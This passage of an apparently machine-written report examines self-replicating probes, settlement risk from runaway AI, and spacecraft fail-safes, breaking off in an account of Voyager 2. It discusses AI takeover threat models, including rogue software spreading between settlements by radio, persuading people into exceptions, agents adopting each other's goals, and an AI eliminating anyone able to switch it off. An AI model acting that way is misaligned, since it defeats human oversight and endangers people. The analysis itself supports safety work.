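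Suppose a 100-tonne factory on Ceres, the largest asteroid, copies itself once a year, and every copy does the same. After 53 years the factories would contain almost the whole mass of Ceres, but ten years earlier they would have used less than a thousandth of it. Real factories would run short of power, cooling or some scarce element long before they consumed the asteroid. But most of the damage would come in the last few doublings, so to keep control, operators would have to act while the machines still looked harmless.

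Some theorists have argued that self-replication can never be relied on to stop. Ellery describes one version of this argument, which links von Neumann's constructor to the halting problem. No general method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Ellery answers that species do go extinct, so replication can end. The argument also has a gap, because the proof rules out only a method that works for all programs. An engineer could still write a particular program with a generation limit, a built-in cap on rounds of copying. Whether the cap would survive damage and mutation is a practical question.

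### Decay from one generation to the next

Kowald thinks, based on an argument from cell biology, that self-replicating probes would die out even if nothing capped their replication. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein, so they help build the next ribosomes. If they are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above a critical accuracy, however, the error rate settles at a steady level, as it normally does in living cells.

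A probe faces the same difficulty because its machine tools have to make more machine tools. A slightly misaligned cutter produces a slightly inaccurate gear, which then makes the next cutter worse. This can happen even if the stored plans don't change, so error-correcting codes, which repair data, would not prevent it.

Kowald describes the process with two formulas:

$$S(n) = q^n \qquad\qquad T(n) = \frac{k}{S(n) - S_d}$$

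$S(n)$ is how well the machines of generation $n$ work, where 1 is perfect. The quality parameter $q$ is the share of function that survives each copying, and $T(n)$ is the time needed to build the next copy. Copying fails when function falls to $S_d$, and $k$ sets the overall pace of copying. Kowald's example uses $q = 0.95$, $S_d = 0.1$ and $k = 425$, so the first copy takes 500 years to build.

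After 14 generations, these probes work about half as well as the originals and take more than twice as long to copy themselves. By generation 45, they can no longer copy themselves. They reach 100 light-years in 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never reach 225 light-years. The table, which holds the other assumptions fixed, shows that this limit depends heavily on $q$.

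| Function lost with each copy | Generations until copying fails | Limit of expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 45 | 225 light-years |
| 1 per cent | 230 | 1,150 light-years |
| 0.1 per cent | about 2,300 | about 11,500 light-years |
| 0.01 per cent | about 23,000 | about 115,000 light-years |

With a loss of one part in 10,000, the probes could cross the Galaxy. Kowald calls the formulas a toy model and concedes that a probe with no such limit is possible, but argues that nobody would want to build it. Even with perfect copying, probes would take 40,000 years to reach stars 200 light-years away, while Kowald estimates that members of a species that had abolished ageing would live only about 1,000 years on average. Distant stars are also less of a military threat, and each new one adds less knowledge. Quality control takes time and needs equipment that the probe must also copy. The fastest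 design would therefore accept more faulty parts and fall below the critical accuracy.

Kowald's numbers support this conclusion only for very impatient builders. In the example, errors delay the second copying by about 30 years, so builders interested only in the nearest stars would have little reason to prevent them. But perfect copying would bring the probes to 100 light-years in 20,000 years instead of 29,000. Builders who cared about that distance could spend up to 450 extra years per copy on quality control, and their probes would still arrive no later than error-prone ones. Like the argument from prudence, which fails if one builder is reckless, the conclusion also has to hold for every civilisation, and one patient builder would be an exception.

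Ellery objects that probes could maintain their mechanical accuracy by measuring and calibrating their tools. A workshop that checks each part against a fixed standard, such as a wavelength of light, does not have to pass on its own errors, and engineers have long used less accurate machines to make more accurate ones. The model also gives all probes in a generation the same quality. If some copies were better than others, the better ones would copy themselves faster, and the expansion might continue through them.

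Decay would be a poor safeguard for people living near the machines, even if Kowald were right. After 45 doublings, one machine becomes about 35 trillion, so a fault that stops probes from crossing the Galaxy could still come far too late to protect a settlement in the same asteroid belt.

### Machines that prey on other machines

Damage might also change a probe but leave it working well. According to Science Frontiers, readers who wrote to *Physics Today* about Tipler's argument in 1982 warned that radiation could alter the programs and aims of such machines. The astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand later suggested that some mutants would become predators. Another probe is a better source of refined metal and finished parts than raw rock.

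Forgan tested whether predators could reduce the number of probes enough to explain why nobody has seen any. The model uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use to describe animals that hunt other animals:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = b_R R - d_R R P \qquad\qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = b_P P R - d_P P$$

$R$ is the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators. Prey multiply at the rate $b_R$, and predators destroy them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet, which the product $RP$ represents. Predators multiply by consuming prey and, without prey, die off at the rate $d_P$. When prey are plentiful, predators increase until they have eaten most of the prey. The predators then starve, and the prey recover. With Forgan's values for a single star, one cycle takes 8.6 million years.

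If the star can support only a limited number of prey, which Forgan sets at 20,000, the swings die away and the two populations settle at constant levels. Under the second equation, predator numbers stay constant only when $R = d_P/b_P$, which is 1,000 prey with these values. Predators therefore cut the prey to a twentieth of what the star could support, but do not wipe them out.

Forgan then linked 500 stars in the region of the Galaxy thought to suit life, and both kinds of probe spread from one star by travelling between neighbours. When travel was fairly common, every star soon approached the same balance. When it was very rare, populations varied irregularly from star to star for the first 200 to 400 million years before the whole network settled. In other runs, the prey's growth rate or the number each star could support differed between stars, and the totals kept fluctuating. Large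 numbers of prey survived throughout. At the balance above, 500 stars would hold about half a million prey, so predation would hardly hide the probes.

However, the prey survive partly because the equations let a population shrink to a tiny fraction of one individual and then recover, whereas a real population would be extinct. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) note in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* that biologists call this the "attofox" problem. Forgan also assumes that raw material never runs out and that the stars stay in fixed positions.

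Chen and colleagues have a more basic criticism. A fox cannot live on grass, but a mutated probe would probably still be able to mine asteroids. They therefore give the mutants an income of their own:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy - Bx \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \delta xy - \gamma y + Ay + Bx$$

Here $x$ is the number of original probes and $y$ the number of mutants. The term $Bx$ represents originals turning into mutants at a slow, steady rate, and $Ay$ represents mutants' growth from raw materials. If $A$ is larger than the mutants' death rate $\gamma$, they increase even without originals to prey on. Once there are more than $(\alpha - B)/\beta$ mutants, the originals die faster than they can copy themselves and never recover. The mutants replace them and keep growing exponentially.

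This result changes little about the question of whether aliens exist, since the Galaxy would still be full of probes. It matters much more to anyone who wants to stay in control of the machines. A distant observer counting them would see no problem, but none would be of the kind the operators built, and the original design's safeguards might be gone too. Chen and colleagues treat continued exponential growth as the desired outcome, which is reasonable if the aim is to explore as many stars as possible. Operators who might one day want to stop the machines would see it as the worst case.

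These equations describe machines that meet at a star. Wiley considers what happens while they travel, and argues that predators no faster than their prey cannot catch the expanding front, because the original probes spread outward at full speed and the predators also have to stop to copy themselves. Predators that copied themselves less often might overtake the front in one direction, but not in all directions at once. Predators that arose by mutation east of the home star would not catch the probes heading west before those reached the Galaxy's edge. They could still leave a "predator shadow", an unexplored region beyond where they arose, and enough separate mutations might enclose the original probes completely.

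Wiley thinks enclosure is unlikely because it would require so many dangerous mutations. But even if the front escapes, the probes that remain at explored stars do not, as Nicholson and Forgan observe. The builders' home also lies behind the front, where predators can reach it. A mutation could therefore endanger the builders without endangering the probes heading away from them.

### Whether anyone could build one

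Estimates of when self-replication will be feasible range from soon to perhaps never. Ellery calls it a near-term capability for humanity and expects it may arrive before interstellar propulsion. The conference abstract *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* describes research on 3D-printing entire robotic machines from extraterrestrial materials. It treats this progress as support for Tipler's argument, on the grounds that if humans are already developing the technology, older civilisations should have finished it.

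Marinko (2026), a metallurgist with a career in industrial process engineering, is much less confident about self-replicating probes. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, a guest essay that was not peer reviewed, argues that the phrase "mines local material and builds a copy" hides the hardest part, which is processing the material. On Earth, plants concentrate ore with the help of gravity, water and air, which an asteroid lacks or has very little of. Furnaces need linings that withstand great heat, and making those linings requires another furnace. Marinko knows of nobody who has worked out this loop in the detail a real process plant would need.

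Another obstacle to self-replication is the parts that a machine cannot make for itself. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a self-replicating system could make 90 to 96 per cent of its own components and would receive the rest from Earth. Marinko points out that the rest includes the most difficult parts to make, including computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation. Ellery's own plan for a self-repairing starship has the same problem with chips.

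Dependence on supplies from Earth would also make the machines easier to control. If a 100-tonne factory can make 96 per cent of its mass, each copy needs four tonnes from Earth, and a thousand copies need 4,000 tonnes. Operators can therefore slow the growth by sending less, or stop it by ending the shipments. They lose some of this control with each improvement that lets the factories make more of their own mass.

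Readers answered some of Marinko's points. Many asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel, which magnets might separate, and some carbon-rich meteorites are 3 to 5 per cent organic matter, which could be a starting material for insulation. Others pointed out that life has copied itself for billions of years. Marinko agrees that this proves physics allows self-replication, but a bacterium can reproduce without building a chip factory. Marinko's concern about materials ageing over tens of thousands of years applies to slow craft. Kowald's probe would fly for only 500 years between stars, though that is still ten times as long as the Voyagers have lasted.

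The doubts are strongest for a small probe that has to do everything alone. A factory on the Moon or Mars would have some gravity, and it could import its chips. Machines that make most of their own parts could therefore appear in settlements long before anyone builds a self-replicating probe, if anyone ever does.

### What the absence of alien machines implies

Sagan's reply to Tipler, as quoted by Universe Today, that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence" is only partly right. How strongly a failed search counts against the existence of alien probes depends on how likely it was to find them. Suppose someone puts the probability that alien probes are in the Solar System at 50 per cent. If the searches so far had a 10 per cent chance of detecting them, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 47 per cent. If the probes consumed whole asteroids, and the searches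 had a 99 per cent chance of detecting them, it falls to 1 per cent.

The absence of observed machines is thus good evidence that none nearby are consuming resources on a large scale, but weak evidence against less conspicuous ones. In a 1983 paper quoted by Centauri Dreams, Freitas similarly argued that observations rule out only civilisations whose technology is aggressive and highly visible. NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no probe at Vesta or Ceres, which Kowald considers likely landing places, but a machine there could be small, buried or long defunct. Ellery expects that traces of asteroid mining would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes.

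To show how large the puzzle is, Wiley estimated that between 100 and 100 billion self-replicating probes should be in the Solar System today. The estimate multiplies the number of societies that have ever existed in the Galaxy by the fraction that send such probes, the number of missions each of those societies starts, and the fraction of the Galaxy each mission reaches. The low end assumes 100,000 societies. With only one society, the same cautious values for the other factors give 0.001 probes. The range mostly reflects the guess about how common civilisations are, and it assumes that every probe that arrived is still there.

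*The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) reports work by the astronomer David Kipping, who asks why self-replicating machines have not arrived from other galaxies either, since they might survive the voyage. Including other galaxies increases the number of civilisations that could have built such machines. This strengthens Tipler's argument only if the machines are feasible, because otherwise every civilisation would meet the same obstacle.

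A more alarming explanation is the Berserker hypothesis, named after novels by Fred Saberhagen, in which self-replicating probes have destroyed other civilisations, perhaps soon after each one discovered radio. Ellery suggests that two civilisations that know nothing of each other's intentions, and expect to meet only once, may each decide that it is safer to strike first. Like Tipler's argument, the hypothesis requires only one civilisation to build such probes. But probes thorough enough to destroy a galaxy's civilisations should also have reached the Solar System, and life on Earth has survived for billions of years. The probes may attack only after detecting radio signals, which people have sent for little more than a century. That would make the hypothesis consistent with what astronomers see, but it would also leave few ways to test it.

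Earth's survival is weaker evidence that self-replicating machines are safe than it seems, because nobody could raise the question on a planet that the machines had already destroyed. The lack of any sign of such machines has very different implications for human builders depending on its cause. If the machines are impossible, there is nothing to control. If every earlier civilisation chose not to build them out of fear, the danger may be severe. If there were no earlier civilisations, the lack of any sign is not evidence of how such machines behave.

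Ellery proposes looking on the Moon for unusual ratios of isotopes, which nuclear reactors built from lunar material would have left behind. Finding such ratios would show that at least one builder had succeeded, but we would learn little about whether that builder kept control. In Forgan's model, populations of probes rise and fall over millions of years, while people have searched for less than a century, so even a confirmed probe would be evidence about only one moment in that history.

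## Whether more settlements raise or lower the danger

Advocates of settling other planets often argue that humanity would be safer with more than one home. If the threat is a runaway AI, that depends on whether the disaster stays where it starts. On one view, each settlement is a refuge where people could survive after an AI elsewhere had killed everyone around it. On the opposing view, each settlement is another place where such an AI could arise, far from anyone able to notice or stop it. Nobody lives on another planet yet, so both views rest on argument and calculation.

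### Settlements as refuges

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) suggests that AI may explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. A "Great Filter" is a barrier that stops almost every species from spreading through space. Garrett, an astronomer, thinks most species reach this barrier before they have a lasting home on a second planet, because AI advances about as fast as computing does, while settlers have to solve problems of energy, materials and medicine that could take centuries. Rival states might let AI make military decisions so quickly that a small conflict turns into nuclear war. Later, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might decide that keeping people alive takes too many resources and kill them with an engineered virus.

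Garrett checks the idea against the Drake equation, which estimates the number $N$ of civilisations in the Galaxy that are sending radio signals at any one time. With optimistic figures for the origin of life and intelligence, it reduces to

$$N \approx 0.01\,L$$

where $L$ is the number of years a civilisation keeps transmitting. If AI ends most of them after 100 to 200 years, there are only one or two at a time, and astronomers should expect to hear nothing. This is weak evidence for the filter, because rare life would explain the silence just as well. Garrett notes that biologists put the figures for life and intelligence many orders of magnitude lower. If they were a million times lower, $N$ would be about 0.01 even if every civilisation lasted a million years.

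The case for refuges holds even if the filter isn't real. Garrett argues that if an AI destroyed the people on one planet, those on other planets could survive and learn from the mistake. Separate outposts could also test advanced AI without putting everyone at risk. Al Globus, who defends space settlement in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, likewise imagines using research stations surrounded by thousands of kilometres of vacuum, and destroying a station if an experiment got out of hand. Someone would have to notice the problem in time, though, and in 2026 OpenAI took 68 days to uncover what its own agents were doing on Earth.

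A refuge also has to survive without Earth. A Martian town that imported its chips and medicines would last only until its stocks ran out. Garrett estimates that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades and a self-sustaining settlement perhaps centuries later, so the refuge would probably be ready too late for the first disaster of this kind. Earth could also no longer restrain a self-sustaining settlement by withholding supplies.

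Another objection is that a capable AI could follow people to their refuge. Garrett expects a machine civilisation to be well suited to space travel and able to spread through the Galaxy, which is hard to reconcile with the filter. An AI that killed its makers and then expanded would leave signs we could detect, so the filter explains the absence of such signs only if the AI usually perishes too, as it might in a nuclear war. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that civilisations that survive the arrival of AI and autonomous industry would have no obvious reason not to send out at least some quiet probes. The reasons it lists for sending them, such as preserving knowledge and keeping options open, could also apply to a machine that had replaced its makers.

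### Settlements as new sources of danger

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the international relations scholar Daniel Deudney argues that colonising space threatens human survival. Settlers on different worlds would grow apart in their bodies and values and have no common government, and the technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. According to Crawford's 2022 review, Deudney wants people to give up colonising Mars and the asteroids for at least several centuries. The book has little on AI, but its main point on the subject, according to Cody Fenwick's *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022), is that Earth could not prevent a colony from developing an unfriendly AI because the colony would be beyond its direct influence.

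A Centauri Dreams review of the book objects that staying at home would not avoid the dangerous technologies, since countries and companies are developing them on Earth anyway. This is true of AI, so the first settlements would add little to the danger. If ten organisations on Earth each had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance of at least one failure would be 9.6 per cent. An eleventh organisation, on Mars, would raise it to 10.5 per cent. The objection is much weaker for thousands of settlements, which could far outnumber the developers on Earth.

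Torres, a philosopher, reached a conclusion like Deudney's in a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) quotes the article's advice on colonisation that "the longer the delay, the better". A shorter version, *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018), says the risk of human annihilation could rise in a colonised universe. In a passage that Subjective News Reader (2018) reprinted, Torres compares settlers to animals that reach a new island and evolve into new species. In the *Futures* article, Torres expects the settlers' descendants to live in what Thomas Hobbes called a state of war, in which each fears attack because no shared authority protects it.

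The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in the same journal, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), that Torres treats very different distances alike. He argues that delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System are trivial for government, that delays of years or decades are comparable to those of ancient empires, and that only delays of thousands of years or more would have the effects Torres describes. This is convincing about politics, where decisions can usually wait for messages to arrive, but less so about AI. Software can copy itself in minutes, whereas a rebel governor needs months to raise an army.

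Ćirković also expects the descendants of humans, once they are no longer biological, to lose the aggression that natural selection gave their ancestors. But selection needs only copying, variation and unequal success, and machines can have all three. Ćirković relies on this a few pages later, when he argues that an AI devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. If so, the systems that expanded best would win, and they would not necessarily be peaceful.

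Jordan Stone, then a PhD student, took the argument from numbers furthest in an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025). The essay lists disasters that could start at one star and destroy a whole galactic civilisation, including hostile superintelligence and self-replicating machines. Stone argues that with enough independent star systems and enough time, one system will almost certainly start such a disaster, so people should not travel to other stars until they have worked out how to govern a galaxy. Stone acknowledges that the essay's probabilities are guesses, and later explained that "probably" in the title meant just over 50 per cent.

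### A calculation with a hundred settlements

A single formula can hold both arguments. The calculation here is this report's own, and nobody has measured any of the values it uses. Suppose there are $n$ settlements, and in any century each has an independent chance $p$ of failing, meaning that an AI system there escapes control and kills everyone in the settlement. A failed settlement then overruns all the others with probability $s$. The chance that everyone everywhere dies is

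$$T = 1-(1-ps)^n + [p(1-s)]^n$$

The first part, $1-(1-ps)^n$, is the chance that at least one failure spreads. The last term covers the case where every settlement fails separately, and it is negligible when there are more than a few settlements.

If each of 100 settlements has a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. If failures cannot spread, total loss is practically impossible, and the settlements serve as refuges. If each failure has a one in ten chance of spreading to all the others, the chance of total loss is about 9.5 per cent, against 1 per cent for a single settlement. With $n$ settlements, the risk of total loss is the same as for a single settlement when $s$, the chance that a failure spreads, is about $1/n$, or 1 per cent in this case.

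| Number of settlements | Total loss if $s$ = 0.1% | Total loss if $s$ = 1% | Total loss if $s$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

The second settlement brings most of the benefit in every column. After the first few, each new settlement adds hardly any protection and slightly raises the chance of a disaster that spreads.

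In a reply to Stone, the philosopher Toby Ord found the same pattern. In Ord's example, each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone. The risk to humanity is lowest with about six planets, and with a million planets it reaches 63 per cent per century. Ord stressed that these values were arbitrary. On these values, humanity would still be safer than on one planet until it had settled about 105,000.

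Refuges protect individual settlers less than they protect the species. Even if failures never spread, someone in one of the hundred settlements has the same 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster as someone on a lone planet. If $s$, the chance that a failure spreads to the other settlements, is 10 per cent, the settler's risk rises to 10.3 per cent, because a failure in any of the other 99 settlements could also reach theirs.

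Both models also assume that survivors resettle the places that were lost. Suppose they don't, and each of 100 settlements has a 1 per cent chance of failing per century. The last one would then survive, on average, only about five times as long as a single settlement would, even if failures never spread between them.

Stone's conclusion that disaster is nearly certain depends on the risk staying constant. With 100 settlements and $s$ at 10 per cent, ten centuries at constant risk give a 63 per cent chance of total loss. If people halved $p$ every century, the chance would never exceed about 18 per cent. Halving might be realistic for a hundred settlements, but to keep the risk from 100 billion star systems at 1 per cent per century, each system would have to keep its own chance of starting a galactic disaster below one in ten trillion.

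### What can travel between settlements

Whether more settlements raise or lower the danger therefore depends on $s$, which depends on how a failure spreads between settlements. Globus thinks that even a superintelligence might have difficulty crossing the vacuum between them. That is reasonable for machinery, which needs fuel and months or years of flight. But Ćirković, who otherwise agrees with Globus, points out that self-reproducing software could spread by radio far more easily than an army could by ship.

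How easily a rogue AI system could copy itself to a settlement on another planet depends partly on the speed of the link. If the system's model fills a terabyte of storage, a radio link that carries a million bits a second would need about 93 days to send it, long enough for someone to notice the traffic. A link a hundred times faster would need about 22 hours. If the receiving settlement already ran the same model, the rogue system might only need to send a short message that changed the local copy's behaviour.

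Events on Earth provide some evidence for this route. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went from one company's computers to another's over ordinary connections, and OpenAI found that agents had adopted goals from one another. This shows that a failure can move between organisations without any hardware moving. It doesn't give a value for $s$, because the agents were doing cybersecurity exercises and Hugging Face recovered.

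Settlements could protect themselves by refusing software from elsewhere, but they would still need contact to learn from another planet's mistakes, as Garrett's survivors are supposed to do. A settlement might accept reports for people to read and reject anything a computer could run. Even then, a persuasive enough AI system could talk the readers into making an exception.

### Attack and defence

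A rogue system that could not get in by radio might attack physically. Stone expects attackers to win in the end because destruction has always been easier than protection. For example, within an hour, nuclear weapons could destroy a country that took thousands of years to build. A self-replicating probe could also study a settlement's defences and redesign itself to beat them.

Ćirković argues that defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of several orders of magnitude. They can see what is coming, their supplies are close by, and they can concentrate their forces, while an attacker has to bring everything across interstellar space. If they were losing, they could destroy whatever the attacker had come for, and the attacker could plunder billions of undefended stars instead. The last two points would deter only an attacker that wanted resources, not an AI system trying to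 eliminate anyone who might switch it off.

Lukas Finnveden, in another reply to Stone, gives a physical reason to think defence has the advantage. To destroy something very far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small spot, and the target can spoil the aim by moving unpredictably. An attacker at Proxima Centauri would see a habitat near the Sun as it was 4.24 years ago, and a laser beam would take another 4.24 years to arrive. Over those 8.48 years, a habitat accelerating in a random direction at a millionth of a metre per second squared would move about 36 million kilometres from its expected position. Between Earth and Mars at their farthest, the same acceleration would move it about three and a half metres during light's round trip. A planet cannot dodge, so Finnveden's argument applies much more strongly to free-floating habitats near other stars than to a town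 on Mars.

Finnveden also thinks an advanced civilisation could spot hostile self-replicating machines and destroy them before they became too numerous. That would be hard if the machines began at a star where nobody lived. If their number doubled every year, observers 4.24 light-years away would see only about one machine for every 19 that existed.

On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on Stone's essay expects the question to arise late, because people would almost certainly build a superintelligence before they had an interstellar civilisation. Backups spread across many places could then restore most of what a local attack destroyed, if the same government still controlled enough of the surrounding territory. Stone accepts this order of events but is more concerned about the first colonising mission, which might start an expansion that nobody could later call back.

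### Shared software

The 63 per cent chance of at least one failure among a hundred settlements assumes that they fail independently. They probably wouldn't, since most would buy or copy their AI from a few developers. If one failure in twenty came from a flaw that every settlement shared, and it made them all fail at once, the chance of losing every settlement would be at least 0.05 per cent per century, however many there were.

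Shared software can also lower the danger, as a commenter called OscarD pointed out in a reply to Stone. If all hundred settlements ran the same system and always failed together or not at all, the chance of total loss would be 1 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for independent systems with $s$ at 10 per cent. So uniform software is safer than varied software only when failures spread easily. But uniformity may itself make failures spread more easily, because whatever corrupts one copy is likely to work on the others. OscarD's own worry was that making all settlements behave alike would take away much of their freedom to differ politically.

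Michael St Jules, also replying to Stone, raised a subtler way the settlements' risks could be linked. The 1 per cent may reflect uncertainty about a shared AI design instead of how often it actually fails. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that the design never fails, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that it fails in one settlement in ten each century. The average risk is still 1 per cent per settlement, but the chance of at least one failure among a hundred settlements falls from 63 to 10 per cent. With $s$ at 10 per cent, the chance of total loss falls less, from 9.5 to 6.3 per cent, because several settlements would fail together if the design was bad. A first century without failures would then be strong evidence that the design was safe, but that evidence might not apply to a new version.

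Several of Stone's critics would rather reduce the risk at its source. A commenter called Buck suggested sending AI monitors with settlers to enforce common rules, and Finnveden agreed. If the monitors worked, they could make a settlement less likely to fail and a failure less likely to spread. But they would also be the one piece of software that every settlement had to run, and they would have authority over the people there. To reduce the risk, they would have to be much less likely to fail than the systems they monitored.

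## Safe modes, timers and other ways to stop a distant system

An AI monitor sent with settlers would have to judge when something had gone wrong, and its judgement could fail. Engineers also use simpler protections called fail-safes, such as a household fuse, which bring a system to a less harmful state when something goes wrong, without needing a correct decision at that moment. Spacecraft carry several, and space agencies have published how they work, so there is better evidence about fail-safes than about rogue probes. Nearly all of that evidence concerns breakdowns, though, and a device that copes with a dead receiver may not contain a capable system that works against it.

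### Machines that can stop and machines that can't

Machines that do no harm when they stop are the easiest to protect. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a typical arrangement in industry. A sensor detects that a machine is running too fast or a chemical plant is too hot, and the electronics cut the power to the motor or open a valve to relieve the pressure. Because the electronics can fail too, a self-checking circuit operates a second switch. Even this is not completely fail-safe, since the protection may be out of order when a fault occurs.

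A space shuttle on its way to orbit could not simply switch off. According to United Space Alliance (2007), a NASA contractor, the shuttle's computers had to be "fail operational" after one failure, meaning that everything still worked. After a second failure of the same kind, they had to be "fail safe", meaning that the craft was still safe even if it had lost some functions.

One machine can need both kinds of protection at different times. A probe coasting between planets can turn off nearly everything and wait, but a probe that shuts down its engine while braking into orbit will fly past the planet. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes the practice used on Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini. During critical events such as braking into orbit, fault protection must put completing the event ahead of keeping the spacecraft safe, which reverses the usual priorities.

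On a crewed flight, life support is a critical event that lasts the whole mission. On the Apollo flights, switches and relays handled the critical environmental controls. 512 Pixels' *Building Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* contrasts this with Orion, the capsule that carried four people around the Moon in April 2026. Orion's computers manage nearly all safety-critical functions, including life support, and have to keep running through hardware faults and radiation damage "without a single second of downtime".

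A settlement would have more time than a capsule, but not much. A person breathes out roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. If 50 people live in 5,000 cubic metres of sealed air and the equipment that removes the gas stops, the carbon dioxide level rises by about half a percentage point a day. It passes 1 per cent on the second day and reaches 4 per cent, which is immediately dangerous, after about a week. By comparison, JPL expects its spacecraft to be able to wait for two weeks. An AI that runs the air supply therefore has no simple safe state, meaning a condition in which it can wait without causing harm, and something else has to take over before it can stop.

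### How safe mode works

Safe mode starts with a monitor, a small program that compares a measurement with a preset limit. Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that a monitor may count consecutive readings outside the limit, so that a passing glitch does not trigger a response. If the count gets too high, a stored routine takes over. It cancels the current sequence of commands, switches off everything inessential, turns the craft so that it neither overheats nor freezes, and switches to a low-gain antenna, whose broad beam does not need precise pointing. If these aims conflict, JPL protects the hardware first, then the link that brings commands up, then the link that sends data down.

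The craft then waits for people on the ground to diagnose the fault and carry out the restart. JPL puts an automatic response on board only if it would be impractical for ground staff to respond, or if the fault needs action within two weeks. A stuck fuel valve on Cassini, the probe that went into orbit around Saturn in 2004, would have needed an automatic response because the tank pressure could have become catastrophic before the first warning reached Earth, more than an hour later.

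*Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) lists the six times that Cassini had entered safe mode by then. Two followed operators' mistakes and two followed cosmic-ray hits. The other causes were a misaligned star sensor and a control setting that was too sensitive. Safe mode is valuable largely because a spacecraft can enter it without first identifying the cause of the problem.

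Safe mode works only if the craft can wait, however. In safe mode, Cassini transmitted 5 bits a second, so sending one megabyte would take about 18 days. That was tolerable during the cruise to Saturn. Once there, Cassini needed three small course corrections on every orbit, and a two-week recovery could have taken it off its planned route. Engineers therefore added a routine that switched to the main antenna an hour after safe mode began and raised the rate to 1,896 bits a second.

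At Proxima Centauri, a safe state would have to last at least 8.48 years to allow one exchange with Earth, about 220 times JPL's two weeks. Hein and Baxter accept that a probe there could not wait for orders. A flyby craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cover the distance between Earth and the Sun in 83 minutes, so entering safe mode at the wrong moment could make it miss the entire encounter.

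### Watchdogs and voting computers

If a computer freezes, any monitor running on it freezes too, so spacecraft also use a watchdog timer. This is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that software must keep resetting. If the software hangs, the counter reaches zero and the hardware restarts the computer or switches to a spare. A watchdog that needed a regular signal from each thread of Remote Agent, the AI that deadlocked on Deep Space 1, might have caught the problem within seconds. But a watchdog can miss a program that computes nonsense or competently pursues the wrong goal, because a program that is still running can keep resetting the timer.

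Redundant computers can catch some wrong answers by voting. During launch and landing, four of the Shuttle's five computers ran the same software on the same data. Johnson, in *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study*, quotes a description that says they cross-checked their results about 440 times a second. If one computer missed two synchronisation codes in a row, the others voted it out. The remaining three could still outvote a faulty one. With only two left, a disagreement would show that one was wrong but not which one.

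Orion uses a different scheme. NASA describes two main computers, each with two flight computer modules. According to *Artemis II’s Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026), each module is a pair of processors that check each other, so eight processors run the flight software at once. If the two in a pair disagree, the module "fails silent", meaning it sends nothing, so no wrong answer reaches the thrusters. This works well for a thruster command because another module can supply it. Orion also carries independent backup flight software on different hardware in case every module fails silent at once.

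All such schemes depend on the computers failing separately. If each of three computers gives a wrong answer once in a hundred times, independently, then at least two are wrong together about three times in 10,000. But if the mistake is in software they share, all three give the same wrong answer and the vote doesn't catch it. The Shuttle's fifth computer therefore ran different software, which Johnson notes was written by a different company. Three copies of one AI model would also share whatever goal they had learned in training. Models from different developers might check each other better, but only as far as their training differed.

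Redundancy also protects against only a limited number of faults. *Notional 1FT Voting Architecture with Time-Triggered Ethernet* (Loveless, 2016) outlines a NASA design in which three computers with identical software keep working after one fault. Protection against further faults relies on spares and the crew.

### Timers that look for a lost signal

A healthy craft may still be deaf to its operators. Most interplanetary spacecraft therefore carry a command-loss timer. Cassini's, in Morgan's account, counted down second by second from a value of several days, and every command from Earth set it back to the start. If it reached zero, the software assumed that the craft could no longer receive commands and worked through a list of remedies:

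1. It switched to a backup oscillator, went into safe mode and pointed the main antenna at the Sun, since Earth is never far from the Sun as seen from Saturn. Then it waited 15 hours for a command.
2. It began swapping radio units for their spares, and paused for five to seven hours after each group of changes so that engineers could try the new combination.
3. After about five days and 20 hours it handed over to the second main computer, which started the list again.

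Cassini's command-loss routine would have kept looping until a command got through. The spacecraft's other protective routines all switched themselves off after their final step, so that a false alarm could not keep them running.

Each pause lasted for at least two round trips of the signal. Two round trips to Proxima Centauri take 17 years, so a list with 20 pauses would take about 340 years to complete once. Operators on Earth could make this much shorter by repeating the same command continuously for years. The probe would then need to stay in each configuration only long enough to receive one repetition.

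### Voyager 2 and Hitomi

On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth. The probe was 19.9 billion kilometres away, and contact stopped in both directions. According to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023), the probe automatically resets its orientation several times a year, and the next reset was due on 15 October. That reset would have happened even if nobody had noticed the fault.

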